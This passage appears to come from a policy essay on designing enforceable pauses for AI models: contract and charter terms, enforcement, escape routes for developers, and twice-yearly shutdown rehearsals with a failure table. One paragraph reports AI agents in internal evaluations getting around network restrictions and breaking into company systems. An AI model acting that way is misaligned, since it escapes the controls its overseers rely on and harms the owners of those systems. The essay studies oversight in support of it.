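A fiduciary out could undo the whole clause, because a board under commercial pressure may decide that its duty to shareholders requires it to restart the model. The Goosehead case offers useful wording. The insurance company's board could act without its founders' consent only if it reasonably determined that this was "necessary to comply with its fiduciary duties", and it normally had to give them notice and hear their objections first. An AI company could likewise require its board, before restarting the model, to hear the two members who started the pause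 and to publish its reasons. But if the pause is in the charter, the directors' duties should already take account of it, so the drafter has a good argument for omitting the fiduciary out.

### Who can enforce the clause, and what outlasts the body

Usually, only the parties that signed a contract can enforce it. If the developer ignores a pause, the members who ordered it may have no right to sue, because the contract is between the developer and its shareholders, or among the companies that set up the body. The contract should give any two members that right and provide for their legal costs. A charter provision gives shareholders a clearer claim, because section 124 lets them ask a court to stop a corporation from exceeding its powers. It also lets Delaware's Attorney General ask a court to stop unauthorized business, but it gives no such right to users or other people whom the model might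 harm.

Schuett and colleagues point out that an ethics board can't force a company to comply even when its decisions are legally binding, and that the worst legal consequence the company faces is liability under the contract. Damages will not bring back a model that people have already downloaded, so the pause has to work without a court. The engineer on duty should have standing orders to take the model offline as soon as the notice arrives, without waiting for the chief executive's approval. Any cloud company that also runs the model should have the same orders.

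A developer might also escape a pause by leaving the body or abolishing it. Schuett and colleagues note that a company's management or directors can disband an internal ethics board at will, and that Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a developer facing a costly stop could restructure or move the work to another country, and that the contract should cover these cases in advance. For the five-member body, it could provide that:

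- a pause in force continues after a developer leaves or the body closes, and the arbiter still decides when the conditions for resuming have been met;
- the pause also binds any company that buys or copies the model;
- leaving takes six months' notice, during which all the rules apply;
- the arbiter keeps the incident records, and former members still report new faults.

The members should set aside money for the arbiter when they join. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract will not restrain a developer determined to escape it, and expect that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation. They also suggest having binding stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign isn't the only one bound.

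### Rehearsing a pause

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop an AI system is only "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. Their evidence is mostly analogies with older institutions, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject. But a rehearsal takes little effort compared with the harm of discovering in an emergency that nobody can turn the model off.

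The body could rehearse twice a year, with an outside observer and without telling members the exact day. Most of the exercise can use a copy of the model that serves no customers. Once a year, the engineers should also take the live model offline for ten minutes at a quiet hour, after warning customers who depend on it. At the invented cost of $10 million a day, ten minutes offline would cost about $70,000.

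The exercise should begin with an ambiguous sign of trouble, such as an unexpected connection in a server log. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. An exercise that gives members a clear report at the start would leave out the work of recognizing the problem, which took two months in this case.

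The observer then asks one member not to answer messages, a second to declare a conflict of interest and a third to stall. The others do not know who has which part. The arbiter gets a technical question whose answer the observer already knows. The exercise ends when the model is running again and the members have filed their records.

| What to record | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Time from the first alert to the notice | An engineer saw the alert and did not know whom to tell |
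| Time from the notice until the last copy is offline | The engineer on duty asked a manager for permission, or a partner's copy kept running |
| Who voted, and when | Fewer than three votes by the deadline, or an alternate who could not open the evidence |
| The arbiter's answer | It came late, was wrong, or went beyond the question |
| How the staller behaved | The deadline moved |
| How the model came back | Somebody restarted it before the arbiter had checked the conditions |
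| Decisions that changed after an objection | None in several rehearsals |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. If nobody changes their mind over repeated rehearsals, the members may be following a script. The body should give each failure an owner and a date for fixing it, and repeat that part of the exercise soon afterwards. It should publish when it last tested a pause and how long the model took to go offline. If it has never paused a model in a real incident, it should publish that too.

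A rehearsal can show that members know how to pause a model, but not that they will do it when a pause costs $30 million and their colleagues object. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act and have someone review them. The five-member body would record every real incident in which a member considered a pause and decided against it, including the reason and what happened next.
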